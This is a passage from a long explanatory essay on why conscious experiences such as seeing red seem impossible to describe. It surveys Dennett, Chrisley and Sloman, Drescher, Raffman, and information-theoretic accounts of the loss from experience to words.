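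Even if Martha made up a name for how red looks to her, it might not help her tell anyone else. Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley argued in 2003 that some of the concepts people use for their own experiences can't be shared, and they repeat the argument in *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia* (Chrisley and Sloman, 2016). They think of the mind as a virtual machine, a set of processes that runs on the brain much as a web browser runs on a computer. Such a system can monitor its own internal states and sort them into kinds it has worked out for itself. Its labels for these kinds have meaning only in relation to one another and to the history that produced them.

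Chrisley and Sloman think a person's labels for their own states tell other people nothing. If two people each sort their own buttons into numbered tins, "tin 4" means a particular sort of button to one of them but tells the other nothing, and there is no point in asking whether a button belongs in tin 4 without saying whose. In the same way, Anna can wonder whether Ben has a state that plays the same part in his mind as this one does in hers, but she can't meaningfully wonder whether he has *this* kind of state, even if their minds have the same design and history. Ordinary colour words don't have this problem, because they refer to objects that everyone can see.

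On this account, thoughts about qualia can be private and ineffable even though qualia are not. Qualia are properties of the virtual machine, and scientists could in principle observe them. People think of them using labels that nobody else can use, so the qualia themselves seem to them beyond words. Chrisley and Sloman don't claim to know that human minds contain suitable states. If human minds don't, "qualia" may turn out to be like "phlogiston", the name chemists gave to a nonexistent substance they thought burning released.

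The proposal may explain too much. If nobody can share these labels, tuna should be as hard to describe to another tuna eater as to a lifelong vegetarian, but people say "you had to be there" to those who weren't. Chrisley and Sloman could reply that another tuna eater has a label with the same role, which is usually all the speaker cares about. But then the difficulty comes from the vegetarian's lack of experience, as it does on the ability hypothesis. The private labels better explain a different worry, that even someone eating from the same tin might not taste what you taste. Chrisley and Sloman would say that this worry makes no sense if it is about more than the taste's role in each person's mind. Many people will find that hard to believe, because the question seems clear.

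### The realist's complaint

A commenter on *Seeing Red* objected that experience seems to be the only thing people must have to understand it fully. A description of photosynthesis doesn't make anyone photosynthesise, but nobody thinks botanists understand it any less because they can't do it. So a physicalist who points out that Mary has never been in the right brain state also has to explain why that would leave her ignorant of anything.

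Physicalists can answer that photosynthesising wouldn't change how a botanist recognises or thinks about plants, whereas seeing red changes how Mary recognises and thinks about colours. Lewis, Loar and orthonormal all describe her new experience as affecting the system she uses to remember, think and talk. A realist like Chalmers can accept all of this and still say it leaves out what she discovers. A complete diagram of Martha's graph would show why she says she has learned something, but it wouldn't settle whether anything looks red to her.

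That dispute makes little difference when a sighted teacher tries to explain red to a student born blind. The student's brain has never formed the template or concept that seeing red normally produces, and the teacher's words don't produce it either. After comparing red to the sound of a trumpet and the heat of a stove, the teacher gives up and says that red can't be explained. The teacher may well have a red quale when looking at a tomato, but the lesson would fail for the same reasons if the teacher had none.

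## Why do experiences seem to have no parts to describe?

Even two people who have both seen red can't tell each other much about how it looks. Someone looking at a tomato might call its colour bright or warm, compare it to a postbox, and then run out of things to say. They can describe the tomato by its stalk, skin and shape, but its redness seems to be a single quality with no parts to describe.

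People can define a triangle as a closed shape with three sides. Liu (2020) observes in *Explaining the Intuition of Revelation* that when people try to define how red looks, they seem able to say only "It is that". Liu is sympathetic to revelation, the thesis that having an experience puts a person in a position to know the essence of its felt quality. If the thesis is true, people already know what redness is and lack only the words. It is then hard to see how an experience that seems simple could be complicated. Roelofs (2020) quotes philosophers who treat the smooth or "homogeneous" character of experience as a real feature that theories of consciousness must explain.

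Dennett thinks the simplicity is an illusion. His argument in *Quining Qualia* relies on a detector made of cardboard.

### Half of a torn box

Dennett describes an old spy trick, best known from the espionage case of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Someone tears a Jell-O box in two and gives one half to each of two people who will need to identify each other. If the torn edges fit together when they meet, each knows the other is genuine.

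If we call the shape of one torn edge M, the other half of the box is a detector of M, because it fits that edge and practically nothing else. But someone asked to describe M could do little more than hold up the detector and say "the shape that fits this". The trick depends on M being so hard to describe, since a forger could use a good description to make another copy. If someone had cut the box with a razor and a ruler, the edge would be easy to describe and the trick wouldn't work.

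Suppose a tear had only 100 small sections, each bending left, bending right or running straight. That would allow 3¹⁰⁰ possible edges, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, far too many for a forger to guess the right one. Someone could still write down all 100 sections, but a real tear has far more detail, down to the fibres of the cardboard. A good scanner might record it all, which is compatible with Dennett's view because he says only that such properties are "practically" ineffable.

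He applies this to hearing an osprey for the first time. He has read in a bird book that ospreys make short, sharp, cheeping whistles, which is enough to rule out many other birds. Then he hears one and thinks, "So that's what it sounds like". The description was accurate, and he doubts he could improve on it in a thousand words, but it hadn't told him exactly what to expect. He may be tempted to say that he has now detected an ineffable quale, which he could call "S".

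Dennett thinks he has found something more like half a box. Part of his nervous system responds to some property of the osprey's cry, and so far he can identify that property only as the one he detected on that occasion. He doesn't know whether a cry half an octave higher would count as S, or whether the same cry would sound the same to him tomorrow. To find out, he would have to listen to more ospreys under different conditions.

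Dennett agrees with the pure-qualia account that the brain can detect something it can't describe. But he thinks what it detects is a public property of the sound, which other people can study with instruments. Likewise, M is the shape of the other person's half of the box, not an inner quality of the half that detects it. He allows that people's detectors are private in the sense that they differ from one another, but experimenters can measure those differences.

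Dennett's torn box doesn't explain why experiences seem simple, because anyone can see that its jagged edge has parts. It is a better model of an experience that is too detailed for words. Dennett therefore adds that people can recognise a sound or colour without being able to say how they do it, and that this inability creates the illusion of a quality without parts.

### Hearing the parts of a note

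Some qualities that seem simple turn out to have parts. Dennett asks the reader to pluck the lowest string of a guitar. Many people hear a single sound that they can describe only as guitar-like. If they pluck the string again while lightly touching its midpoint, they hear a purer note an octave higher. When they go back to plucking the open string, they can hear that higher note as part of the original sound.

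The open string vibrates about 82 times a second, and also at two, three, four and more times that rate. A finger touching the midpoint stops the vibrations at 82 and its other odd multiples, so the lowest one left is at about 165. The listener's ears were already responding to that vibration when the open string sounded. The pattern of these higher notes, or overtones, lets people tell a guitar from a lute.

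In *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, Dennett (2015) claims that the brain has only low-resolution access to its own states. To illustrate this, he imagines people whose eyes are as bad at locating things as human noses are. When a bird flew past, the whole sky would go "all birdish", and they would find this birdishness peculiar and indescribable. People with normal eyesight can say that a small black bird with a forked tail is heading for the trees. Musicians and wine enthusiasts can improve their resolution with training.

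The two friends got stuck on *do* and *re*, but even the notes of the scale may have a structure. Dennett credits the music psychologist David Huron with explaining the notes' distinctive characters by how the brain represents them. Dennett thinks listeners' expectations may be part of the explanation. Most people who grew up with Western music expect *ti* to lead to *do*, and a tune that stops on *ti* sounds unfinished to them. With this hint, the two friends could at least say that *do* sounds settled and *re* sounds as if it is leading to another note.

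Someone who believes in simple qualia can answer that training replaces one experience with another. On this view, the first pluck of the string produced a simple experience, the third produced a complex one, and each was as it seemed. Dennett also says the experience changes dramatically, and claims only that the listener was responding to the same complex sound throughout. The guitar example therefore doesn't prove that the first experience had hidden parts. But it does make the nature of qualia a poor explanation for what the listener says, because a few seconds' practice was enough to change "I can't describe it" into a description.

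The evidence from training is much weaker for colour. People can see that orange is both reddish and yellowish, but no exercise seems to reveal parts in a pure red. Dennett argues that colours are no simpler than musical notes, but he supports this with a thought experiment rather than a training method.

Dennett also asks why the brain has such low-resolution access to itself. A common answer is that a simple summary is more useful, just as a person can use a computer by clicking on icons without knowing how it works. Dennett accepts this but is more interested in the influence of other people. He discusses Yélî Dnye, the language mentioned earlier for its few colour words, which has 90 distinct speech sounds and well over a thousand ways of inflecting some verbs. Its speakers live on a remote island and have rarely needed to talk to outsiders. Levinson suspects this is why the language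 stayed so complicated, since contact with outsiders tends to simplify a language. Dennett speculates that the need to explain ourselves to others has similarly simplified how we think about our own minds.

If so, people who often talk about smells might notice more parts in them. The naming experiments with the Jahai don't test this, because they measured whether people agreed on a word for a smell, not whether they could pick out its parts.

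### How introspection could hide the parts

In a stage illusion, a sheet hides a woman's head and the audience seems to see a headless woman. The philosopher David Armstrong used this illusion in 1968 to explain why consciousness seems non-physical. When people introspect, they don't perceive that their experiences are brain processes, and they mistake this for perceiving that they are *not* brain processes. They might similarly find no parts in red and wrongly conclude that it has none.

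This explanation relies on introspective opacity, which means that introspection doesn't show us the mechanisms behind a mental state. Chalmers objects that opacity isn't enough. If a tall man blocks our view of a woman's head, she doesn't look headless. Chalmers also has no idea how the processes on his computer work, but they don't seem non-physical to him. Something else must explain why missing information makes experiences seem simple.

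Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, describes the opacity in more detail:

1. Light from a ripe tomato puts the brain into a physical state that red things normally produce.
2. Another brain process responds to the physical features of that state and classifies it.
3. The process makes the result available for speech, but not the features it relied on.
4. The person says that the tomato looks red to them, and can't say how they know.

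Shabasson also suggests why people feel so sure about how things look to them. Someone who doubts that a tomato is red can look again, but they have no comparable way to check whether it *seems* red to them, so they never feel that they might be wrong. Shabasson adds that people who make a judgement assume they have some reason for it, even if they can't say what it is. Someone looking at a tomato will therefore be certain of how it looks and assume they have a reason, but introspection won't show them what it is. This could help explain why people feel they know exactly what red looks like yet can say so little about it.

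Dennett illustrates this opacity with a story about Ned Block. Block had taken a test that flashed words to the left or right of a central point to find out which side of his brain was dominant for language. It was the left side, which deals more directly with words on the right. Block mentioned that the words on the left had looked blurry. Dennett asked whether he had struggled with them because they were blurry, or they had seemed blurry because he was struggling. Block admitted he couldn't tell by introspection. Dennett thinks the difficulty probably caused the blur.

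### Symbols without contents

Gary Drescher, an artificial intelligence researcher, compares qualia to "gensyms", a kind of symbol in the programming language Lisp. A program can check whether two gensyms are the same, but it can't detect any parts or other properties in them. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher* (2016), he thinks the brain may pass on the fact that two sensations differ but nothing about their structure. It might also pass on how far apart two colours are, which would explain why orange seems closer to red than to blue.

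Suppose a program has one part that processes images and another that produces sentences. The image part stores each colour as three numbers: how red or green it is, how yellow or blue it is, and how bright it is. It stores red as (8, 2, 4), orange as (5, 6, 4) and blue as (0, −4, 4). The sentence part never receives these numbers. It receives only the symbols G1 for red, G2 for orange and G3 for blue, and it can request the distance between any two of them. When the camera points at a tomato:

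1. The image part calculates (8, 2, 4) and passes on G1.
2. To name the colour, the sentence part looks up the word stored with G1 and prints "red".
3. To decide whether red is more like orange or blue, it requests two distances. From G1 to G2 is √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5, and from G1 to G3 is √(8² + 6² + 0²) = 10. It prints "orange".
4. To check that this is the colour it has stored as red, it compares the new G1 with the stored one. They are identical, so it prints "definitely red".
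5. To describe what red is like in itself, it searches G1 for parts or properties and finds none. It prints "I can't describe it".

Like the sign discussed earlier, which displays "indescribable" when a table entry is blank, this program has nothing to print about red itself. But it can recognise red with confidence and place it among other colours, so its behaviour is much closer to what people say about colours. In Drescher's model, ineffability comes from a *lack* of access, which reverses the traditional explanation. People usually associate ineffability with the special access each person has to their own mind. An outsider can get the information the program lacks, since anyone who opens its files can read that red is (8, 2, 4), and a neuroscientist could in principle find the corresponding pattern in a brain.

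However, a programmer had to choose what the program prints at step 5, and "No further information" would have been just as good a response to an empty search. People usually treat redness itself as simple, rather than saying that they lack information about red.

### Attributing simple qualities to the brain

Derk Pereboom's "qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis", quoted in Adams (2013), might explain why experiences seem to have no parts to describe. It holds that introspection represents experiences as having qualities they don't have. On this view, introspection represents a brain state as having a simple quality, rather than just leaving out the state's structure.

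Chalmers finds the idea promising because it extends the common explanation of why objects seem to have special colour qualities. Vision may mark similar objects with a made-up quality, and introspection may mark similar brain states, whose physical details it can't access, in the same way. In the program, the sentence part would treat G1 as a simple property of the state it was in, rather than as a label for something it couldn't access.

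Liu asks what it means for introspection to represent an experience inaccurately. If it means having a false belief about the experience, Pereboom has to explain why looking at a tomato doesn't feel like just believing something. If it means having a second experience that misrepresents the first, then the second experience will seem to have a felt quality too, and a third will have to misrepresent the second. Pereboom stops the series by saying that at some level there is only a belief. Liu replies that if none of these experiences feels like anything, it is unclear how they could create the illusion that one of them does.

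This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain away the felt quality of red. Kammerer also argues that Pereboom's theory can't explain why people find it so hard to accept that consciousness is an illusion. But it is easier to explain why people call their experiences ineffable, because a person who merely believed that redness had no parts would say so. Someone who believes in qualia could even accept half of the proposal, and say that introspection correctly detects a felt quality but misrepresents it as simple. They would then have to give up revelation, at least in its strong form.

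Chalmers has a different worry, which is that introspection may not need to invent a new set of qualities. Many philosophers now doubt that an experience of green even *seems* to have a simple quality of its own. They think it seems to be an awareness of greenness, which seems to belong to the grass. This makes little difference to someone trying to describe grass. The green would still seem simple, but because of how vision represents grass rather than how introspection represents vision.

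### Why don't beliefs seem ineffable?

People have no more access to the mechanisms behind their beliefs than to those behind their experiences. They can say that they believe Canberra is in Australia, but they can't tell by introspection how their brains store the fact. Yet beliefs are much less puzzling than experiences, and Chalmers uses this contrast against several explanations of why consciousness seems puzzling, including introspective opacity. He is concerned with the sense of mystery, but a similar objection applies to ineffability. If opacity made mental states seem indescribable, beliefs should seem indescribable too.

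The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that experiences are special because people can tell directly which sense is involved, such as sight or smell. Chalmers answers that people can also tell directly whether they believe something or want it, so it isn't clear why knowing the sense directly would make experiences special.

A better reply builds on the earlier point that people can express a belief by stating it. If the program above stored beliefs, its sentence part might receive something like "in (Canberra, Australia)", which it could turn into a sentence. It still couldn't report how the computer's memory held the belief, but people who ask what you believe don't want to know that. When it receives G1, it has only the word "red" to put into a sentence. Chalmers himself considers a version of this reply, in which the mind represents sensory states as simple qualities and beliefs as relations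 to complex contents.

If this is right, opacity explains ineffability only when it hides the content as well as the mechanism. Even hiding both may not be enough. Someone who walks into a room may sense that something has changed without knowing what. They say "I can't put my finger on it", which is close to an ineffability report, but they assume that there is an answer and that they would recognise it. People looking at a tomato, by contrast, don't feel that they have missed anything about the red.

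Chalmers thinks the best reply may be that people have a sense of acquaintance with their experiences that they don't have with their beliefs. They feel that an experience is directly present to them and that its whole nature is revealed. Someone who felt this about a colour, and had no content to report, would say much as people do that they know exactly what it is like but can't describe it. But Chalmers acknowledges that the sense of acquaintance itself needs explaining. Shabasson's account of certainty is a start, though people can't take a second look at their beliefs any more than at their experiences.

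### Describing colours by their relations

The program could say that red is more like orange than blue, and enough comparisons of this kind might describe red completely. *A Role for Qualia* argues that asking what qualia are is like asking what numbers are, and that the same kind of answer may work for both. One answer about numbers is that three is whatever comes after two and before four, and nothing more. Perhaps red is likewise whatever has a certain place among the colours.

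Some properties that seem to belong to a thing on its own turn out to be relations between it and something else. Dennett takes an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a chemical called phenol-thio-urea that is very bitter to about three-quarters of people and tasteless to the rest. The difference is hereditary. If only the people who could taste it had children, it would eventually be bitter to everyone, without any change to the chemical.

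Psychologists can chart how colours relate by asking people how similar pairs of colours look, then plotting similar colours close together. Kawakita and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, collected such judgements for 93 colours. They used a computer to match one group's chart to another's using only the distances between points, with no information about which colour each point stood for. The computer matched the colours correctly between groups with typical colour vision, but it could not match the charts of colour-blind people to those of people with typical vision.

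So a colour's relations to other colours can be enough to identify it, at least when researchers pool the judgements of many people. These relations don't depend on having words for the colours. Dennett mentions a patient with brain damage who couldn't name the colours he saw but could match and sort them without error.

The traditional objection is that two people could agree about all the relations and still see different colours. John Locke raised this possibility in 1690, and philosophers call it the inverted spectrum. Pessoa's Chloe, who calls grass "green" although it looks red to her, might be an example. Many philosophers now use "qualia" for features of experience that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can vary while what the experience represents stays the same.

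The program shows how an inversion could go unnoticed. If someone reverses the sign of the first number for every colour, red becomes (−8, 2, 4), orange becomes (−5, 6, 4) and blue stays (0, −4, 4). The distance from red to orange is still 5, and the distance from red to blue is still 10. If each symbol still maps to the same word, the program prints the same sentences.

Human colour vision probably isn't so symmetrical. If people could swap red and green without changing any of the distances, Kawakita's computer could not have distinguished them. A simple swap would therefore alter people's similarity judgements, provided those judgements depend on how the colours look to them. But we can still imagine somebody whose qualia all differ from mine but are arranged in exactly the same pattern. A chart would describe everything about that person's colours except what each of them is like. Believers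 in qualia will say that this is the part people can't put into words.

Dennett doubts that there is such a part. He imagines waking up to find that the grass looks red and the sky looks yellow. It would be natural to conclude that a surgeon had inverted your qualia during the night. But the surgeon could have done either of two things:

- swap the signals early in the visual system, so that colours really do look different from before;
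- leave those signals alone and swap the links to memory, so that colours look the same as ever but you compare them with the wrong memories.

You would be equally startled either way, and you couldn't tell from your experience which had happened. A defender of qualia can reply that this is only a problem with memory, and that you would still know how the grass looks *now*. Dennett's example of two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, is meant to go further. Both have stopped enjoying a coffee they used to like. Chase says it tastes the same as it did six years ago but he no longer likes the taste, while Sanborn says the taste has changed. Dennett thinks Chase wouldn't know how to separate the taste from his dislike of it if you asked him to, and that there may be no right answer. He compares this to wearing glasses that turn the world upside down. After several days people get used to them,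 and it seems pointless to insist that the scene must have either turned the right way up or stayed inverted.

The comparison is less convincing for colour than for coffee. It is hard to say how much of a taste is enjoyment, but most people think they can separate how lime green looks from whether they like it. In his 2015 paper, Dennett disputes this with the imaginary case of Mr Clapgras, who wakes up with all his emotional reactions to colours reversed. He can still name and sort colours correctly, but food looks so disgusting that he has to eat blindfolded, and he can't see why anyone would call shocking pink "shocking". Dennett concludes that colours carry many expectations that people don't usually notice. If so, people can say more about a colour than they think, by describing what it leads them to feel and expect. But Mr Clapgras might say, like Chase, that the colours look the same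 and only his reactions have changed.

### Is there anything to name?

Some people who deny that qualia exist say we have no words for the raw feel of red because there is nothing there to name. Dennett, for example, thinks "qualia" refers to nothing. When people try to describe how something looks or smells to them, they mostly use words for its usual cause, such as "lemony" or "the colour of blood". Wittgenstein compared a supposedly private sensation to a thing in a box that only its owner can look into. Whatever is in the box makes no difference to how people use the word for it, and the box might even be empty.

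A missing word is poor evidence that a thing doesn't exist. Dutch speakers have few general words for smells, but they still encounter many smells. If we can't have words for private sensations, we would lack those words whether or not the sensations existed. The claim also fits some experiences better than others. "Pain" doesn't name a cause, since a burn and a stubbed toe both hurt. "Sweet" covers both sugar and saccharin, which are chemically quite different.

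Other critics of qualia say that there is something to name but that it isn't simple. The illusionist in the debate *Phenomenal Consciousness* holds that we mistake complex patterns of reactions for simple qualities when we introspect. Dennett illustrates how something could represent colours and sounds without containing any. He imagines Stone Age hunter-gatherers who watch a DVD, then examine the disc and can't find the colours and sounds in it. They might think it was magic, but they could learn that the disc stores everything the player needs as a pattern of differences. He thinks people who insist that there must be colours in the mind are making the same mistake.

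If these critics are right, a neuroscientist might one day write a book about what happens when someone sees red, and the person seeing it would still say there was nothing to describe. A believer in qualia would reply that the book left out what seeing red is like.

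## How much of an experience is lost on the way to words?

A customer can see that two turquoise paint cards differ, but if the shop assistant takes both away and brings one back, the customer can't tell which one it is. The philosopher Diana Raffman calls this limit on perceptual memory the "memory constraint". Metzinger and Walde write in *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia* that people can tell thousands of exact shades apart by comparing them, but can reliably recognise only four later: pure red, yellow, green and blue.

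Raffman has made a similar point about music. Concert A has 440 vibrations a second, and the next note up on a piano has about 466. A careful listener can hear a difference of two or three vibrations a second, so around ten distinguishable pitches fit between the two notes. Musicians have no everyday names for these pitches.

Metzinger and Walde adopt Raffman's stronger claim that people can't even think about most of the shades they see. People can attend to turquoise34 while the card is in view, but to form a concept of it they would need to be able to recognise it when they see it again. A customer can look at the card and think "I'll take *that* one", so the claim has to be about thoughts that last after the card is out of view. Metzinger and Walde suggest that our ancestors needed fine distinctions mainly for comparing things in front of them, such as ripe and rotten fruit, and that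 storing every shade would have been wasteful. They add that people can refine their colour experience, for example by learning to paint.

If Raffman is right, people can't describe the exact shade turquoise34 because of how memory works, whatever the nature of qualia. A paint shop's instruments can record the shade as three numbers, and the shop can use them to mix it again next year. The numbers are of little use to the customer, because she doesn't remember the shade precisely enough to match them to it.

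### Counting the bits

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, put this kind of loss into mathematics. They treat the richness of an experience as the amount of information in it, and its ineffability as the amount that disappears on the way to words. Their main measure is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If X is the experience and p(x) is the probability of each form it could take, the entropy is

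H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The result is in bits, and it is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions someone would need to ask, on average, to find out which experience it was. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once someone knows Y, such as the speaker's description:

H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

where I(X;Y) is the information that X and Y share.

Suppose a person might see any of 1,024 equally likely shades. The entropy of the shade is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The person's language has eight colour words, each covering 128 shades. Hearing "turquoise" gives a listener 3 bits, because 2³ = 8, but not the other 7 bits needed to tell which of the 128 turquoise shades the person saw.

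While the card is still on the table, the speaker can supply the missing 7 bits by answering seven more yes-or-no questions, such as whether the shade is in the lighter half of the turquoises. Now suppose the card is gone and the speaker remembers only which of 64 groups of 16 the shade belonged to. The speaker has kept 6 bits and lost 4, which no further questions can recover. If the speaker then says only "turquoise", another 3 bits are lost, again making 7 in total. With a rose, most of the detail is lost between memory and words, because people won't give a description as long as a novella. With exact shades, a good deal is lost earlier, between experience and memory.

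### From brain state to listener

Ji and colleagues think the brain discards information in a particular way. They describe working memory, which holds the few things a person currently has in mind, as a system that tends to settle into certain stable patterns of activity called attractors. A ball rolling around a tray with several hollows behaves similarly. In their model, an experience reaches a listener as follows:

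1. Signals from the senses set off activity in working memory, which passes through many brief states.
2. The activity settles near an attractor, as the ball settles in a hollow.
3. Only this stable pattern lasts long enough, perhaps a tenth of a second, for the parts of the brain that produce speech to use it.
4. The speaker turns it into words.
5. The words set off activity in the listener's working memory, which settles near an attractor of its own.

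Many different paths lead to the same hollow, so someone who knows where the ball stopped can't work out how it got there. If X is the path and A is the attractor, then

H(X) = H(A) + H(X|A)

and since H(X|A) is greater than zero, the attractor always holds less information than the path.

An experiment by George Sperling in 1960 suggests how much can be lost. He flashed arrays of letters at people, who could report only about four letters. But if a tone just after the letters vanished told them which row to report, they could report most of that row, whichever it was. So they briefly had more letters available than they could report.

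They may or may not have *experienced* more letters than they reported. Ned Block holds that experience is richer than what people can report, Dennett and others deny it, and *From structure to experience* describes the evidence as still contested. Ji and colleagues leave the question open. If Block is right, experience may include the brief states in step 1, and people lose much of it before they start looking for words. If Dennett is right, experience contains little more than what reaches working memory, and most of the loss comes when people speak.

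*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* gives figures for the size of the gap. The optic nerve carries around 10 million bits a second, from roughly a million fibres each firing about ten times a second. Adults read about four words a second, or 190 bits if each character counts as eight bits. The ratio is more than 50,000 to one, but it doesn't measure how much experience people fail to express, because much of what the optic nerve carries probably never becomes part of anyone's experience.

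The listener causes further difficulties. Suppose that whenever Alice talks about tennis, Bob thinks of Beethoven. Anyone who knew this could work out Alice's topic from Bob's thoughts, so the conditional entropy would be low, but Bob plainly hasn't understood her. Ji and colleagues therefore switch to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. They ask how long a program would have to be to reconstruct Alice's experience s from her message m, with the help of Bob's brain. On average, they show, the length is at most

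H(S|m) + K(Alice|Bob) + c

The first term is the information the message leaves out even for someone who knows how Alice's mind works. The second is the length of the shortest program that would turn a description of how Bob's brain behaves into a description of how Alice's does. The last term, c, is a constant. If Bob has been blind from birth and Alice is describing red, the second term may be very large.

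This fits the common experience that it is easier to explain a feeling to someone like yourself. But the formula only sets an upper limit on how much Bob misses, so a large second term doesn't show that he misses much. The formula does imply that if Alice's words leave little out and Bob is still baffled, their brains must differ a good deal.

Ji and colleagues also conclude that any experience can in principle be described, even to a stranger who has nothing in common with the speaker, because some program of finite length would reproduce it. If so, the second claim of the pure-qualia account is false. But their argument treats an experience as a list of numbers, and someone who believes in qualia will say that Bob could have the whole list and still not know what red is like. Ji and colleagues answer, much as Lewis did about Mary, that knowing how a brain responds to red doesn't make your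 own brain able to respond that way.

### Why doesn't anyone call a photograph ineffable?

A phone photograph has 12 million dots, each with 24 bits of colour, or 288 million bits before compression. A sentence such as "That's my sister outside the station" has fewer than 300 bits. Yet hardly anyone who describes a photograph this way adds that it can't be put into words. The Jahai's broad smell words must also leave out a great deal, but the Jahai hardly ever complained. So losing information isn't enough to make people call something ineffable; something must also make them notice the loss and care about it.

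Ji and colleagues suggest how people might notice the loss. The amount of information lost depends on the state of the brain, so the brain could roughly calculate that amount and report that something is missing. A phone can show a small preview of a photograph with the size of the full file underneath, and anyone who reads the size knows that the preview leaves out a lot, without knowing what. Perhaps people similarly sense that there was more to the rose than they have managed to say.

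Nobody has yet found such a calculation in the brain, and it would register a loss nearly all the time. "I sat on a chair" leaves out the chair's colour, the grain of the wood and the feel of the seat, but no one minds. The suggestion needs a way to distinguish the losses people care about from the ones they don't.

*Wanting to Be Understood* argues that humans, unlike other animals, have a strong drive to make their inner states known to others. The drive may have evolved because small foraging bands had to plan together, and because human infants depended on getting attention from several carers besides their mothers. Apes that have learned artificial symbols use them mostly to get things, and don't invent new ones for how they feel. The paper contrasts them with Joseph, a deaf boy who started school at eleven without any language. Oliver Sacks, who met him, thought he yearned for it. But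 this is a single case reported by a sympathetic observer, and a child might yearn for language for many reasons besides wanting to share his inner states.

According to this proposal, people have an "understanding-monitor" that checks whether a listener has understood them. Speakers behave as if they had one. When two people have to agree on which object they are talking about, the speaker keeps revising the description until the listener identifies it. Speakers can succeed with most subjects, because the listener only has to grasp how something works. A geologist can explain an earthquake to people who have never felt one. But people who talk about their own experience often want the listener to have the feeling too. No description can produce that feeling, so the monitor keeps signalling failure.

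This proposal explains much of what the loss of information alone does not. Someone describing a photograph wants the listener to know who is in it, and one sentence is enough. If the listener wants more, the speaker can send the photograph. Short answers are likewise enough for the Jahai speakers. The proposal might also explain why people say "you had to be there" more often about a wonderful party than about a bus ride, even though both are full of detail.

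Researchers could test this by asking volunteers to describe the same smell to a partner. They would tell half the volunteers that the partner only has to pick the right jar out of three, and the other half that the partner wants to know exactly what the smell is like for them. If the second group said "I can't describe it" much more often, the speaker's aim would matter as well as the smell. Bare qualia wouldn't explain the difference, since both groups would be smelling the same thing.

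The motive doesn't explain everything. People write in private diaries that words fail them, though a defender of the paper could answer that they also want to be understood by themselves. More importantly, an alarm signalling that listeners still don't understand could just as well lead a speaker to say "I'm explaining this badly" or "you aren't listening". Something else has to explain why people so often blame the experience. The proposal also isn't meant as an alternative to believing in experience. According to the paper, experience is richer than any judgement about it, so a believer in qualia could accept both the drive and the monitor.

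### When no information is missing

If Alice and Bob have both learned a number for each of the 1,024 shades and never mix them up, Bob knows exactly which shade Alice means when she says "512", so the conditional entropy is zero. But neither can tell whether shade 512 looks the same to both of them.

Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, calls this leftover "non-collatable". An aspect of experience is non-collatable if there is no reasonable method to find out whether two people in an experiment both have it. Kleiner defines qualia as these aspects. Each person can recognise and label their own qualia to some extent, but the labels only work for that person.

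People can still communicate the relations between their qualia. Alice and Bob can agree that shade 512 is closer to shade 513 than to shade 40, and scientists can compare their judgements. Kleiner follows a suggestion by the philosopher Moritz Schlick that people can communicate the form of experience but not its content. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) illustrates a similar distinction with two machines. They may use quite different internal signals for "rectangle" and "right angle", but once each has tied the words to its own signals, both will report that a rectangle has four right angles.

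Words can fail to convey an experience in two ways. One is a loss of information, which Alice can reduce by saying more. The other, if Kleiner is right, is that some aspects of experience are non-collatable. Saying more won't help with those, because even with a perfect code for the shades, Alice and Bob couldn't compare their experiences of them. Bob may never notice the problem, since their conversations about colour go well.

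Kleiner's definition deliberately leaves open why people can't match these aspects. The reason might be the nature of experience, or just the way brains are built. The definition also depends on what counts as a reasonable method, so an aspect could stop being a quale if scientists found a new way to compare people. Kleiner assumes that any aspect that seems ineffable to the person who has it is also non-collatable, which looks doubtful. The sound of a plucked guitar string seems indescribable to many people, perhaps only because it is unfamiliar. Once they learn to hear its parts, two listeners can compare what they hear part by part.

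### Plain red

Pure red is one of the four colours that people can recognise later, and it has a short and familiar name. If "red" meant exactly that shade, the word would lose no information about which shade it was. Red should therefore be among the easiest colours to put into words, and turquoise34 among the hardest, yet people who discuss ineffability nearly always choose red as their example.

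Ji and colleagues reply that red contains more than it seems to. Most people would call it warm and aggressive, and they connect it with many other things. But someone who lists all these associations is still likely to feel that they have left out the red itself.

Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, discuss the hypothesis that people experience a colour like red in relation to other possible colours. There is much less to say about red's place among the colours than about the rose, even though with 1,024 shades red can be compared with 1,023 others. If three numbers are enough to place each colour, as in the program described earlier, then red's distances from four well-chosen colours fix its position, and all the other comparisons follow from those.

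Metzinger and Walde report that the philosopher Zoltan Jakab takes the opposite view and thinks red is ineffable because it carries too little structured information. An experience of a blue triangle has parts that a speaker can name, so a listener who knows blue and triangles can imagine it. An experience of red only signals that something red is there, and a description can add only that the red is unmixed.

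Metzinger and Walde agree that descriptions can't produce the experience but doubt that this is because it has no parts. Suppose red turned out to consist of two simpler experiences. A speaker could then describe how they combine, but would still have to say what each was like. If those had parts too, the same problem would come up again, and this would continue either until the speaker reached experiences with no parts or forever.

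They also deny that red is a self-sufficient building block of experience. When red light fills a person's whole field of view evenly, the colour fades. In experiments from the 1950s, about 80% of reports after three minutes described no colour. People seem to need edges or contrast to keep seeing red. That is good evidence against the idea that red could be experienced on its own, but it doesn't help people describe how red looks while they see it.

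Information loss is therefore a poor explanation for why two sighted people find red hard to describe to each other. The model does better when the listener has never seen colours, because most of the difficulty then comes from the difference between the speaker's brain and the listener's. For two people who know red equally well, it seems more promising to explain the difficulty by how introspection hides structure than by how much detail the experience contains.

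### Too great for words

Ji and colleagues quote a dictionary definition of "ineffable" as "too great for words", but then define an experience as ineffable when it has more information than people can remember or report, which is a different idea. A parent looking at a newborn child sees about as much detail as a driver looking at a car park, but the parent is more likely to struggle for words. So the amount of detail is not the main reason people call an experience ineffable.

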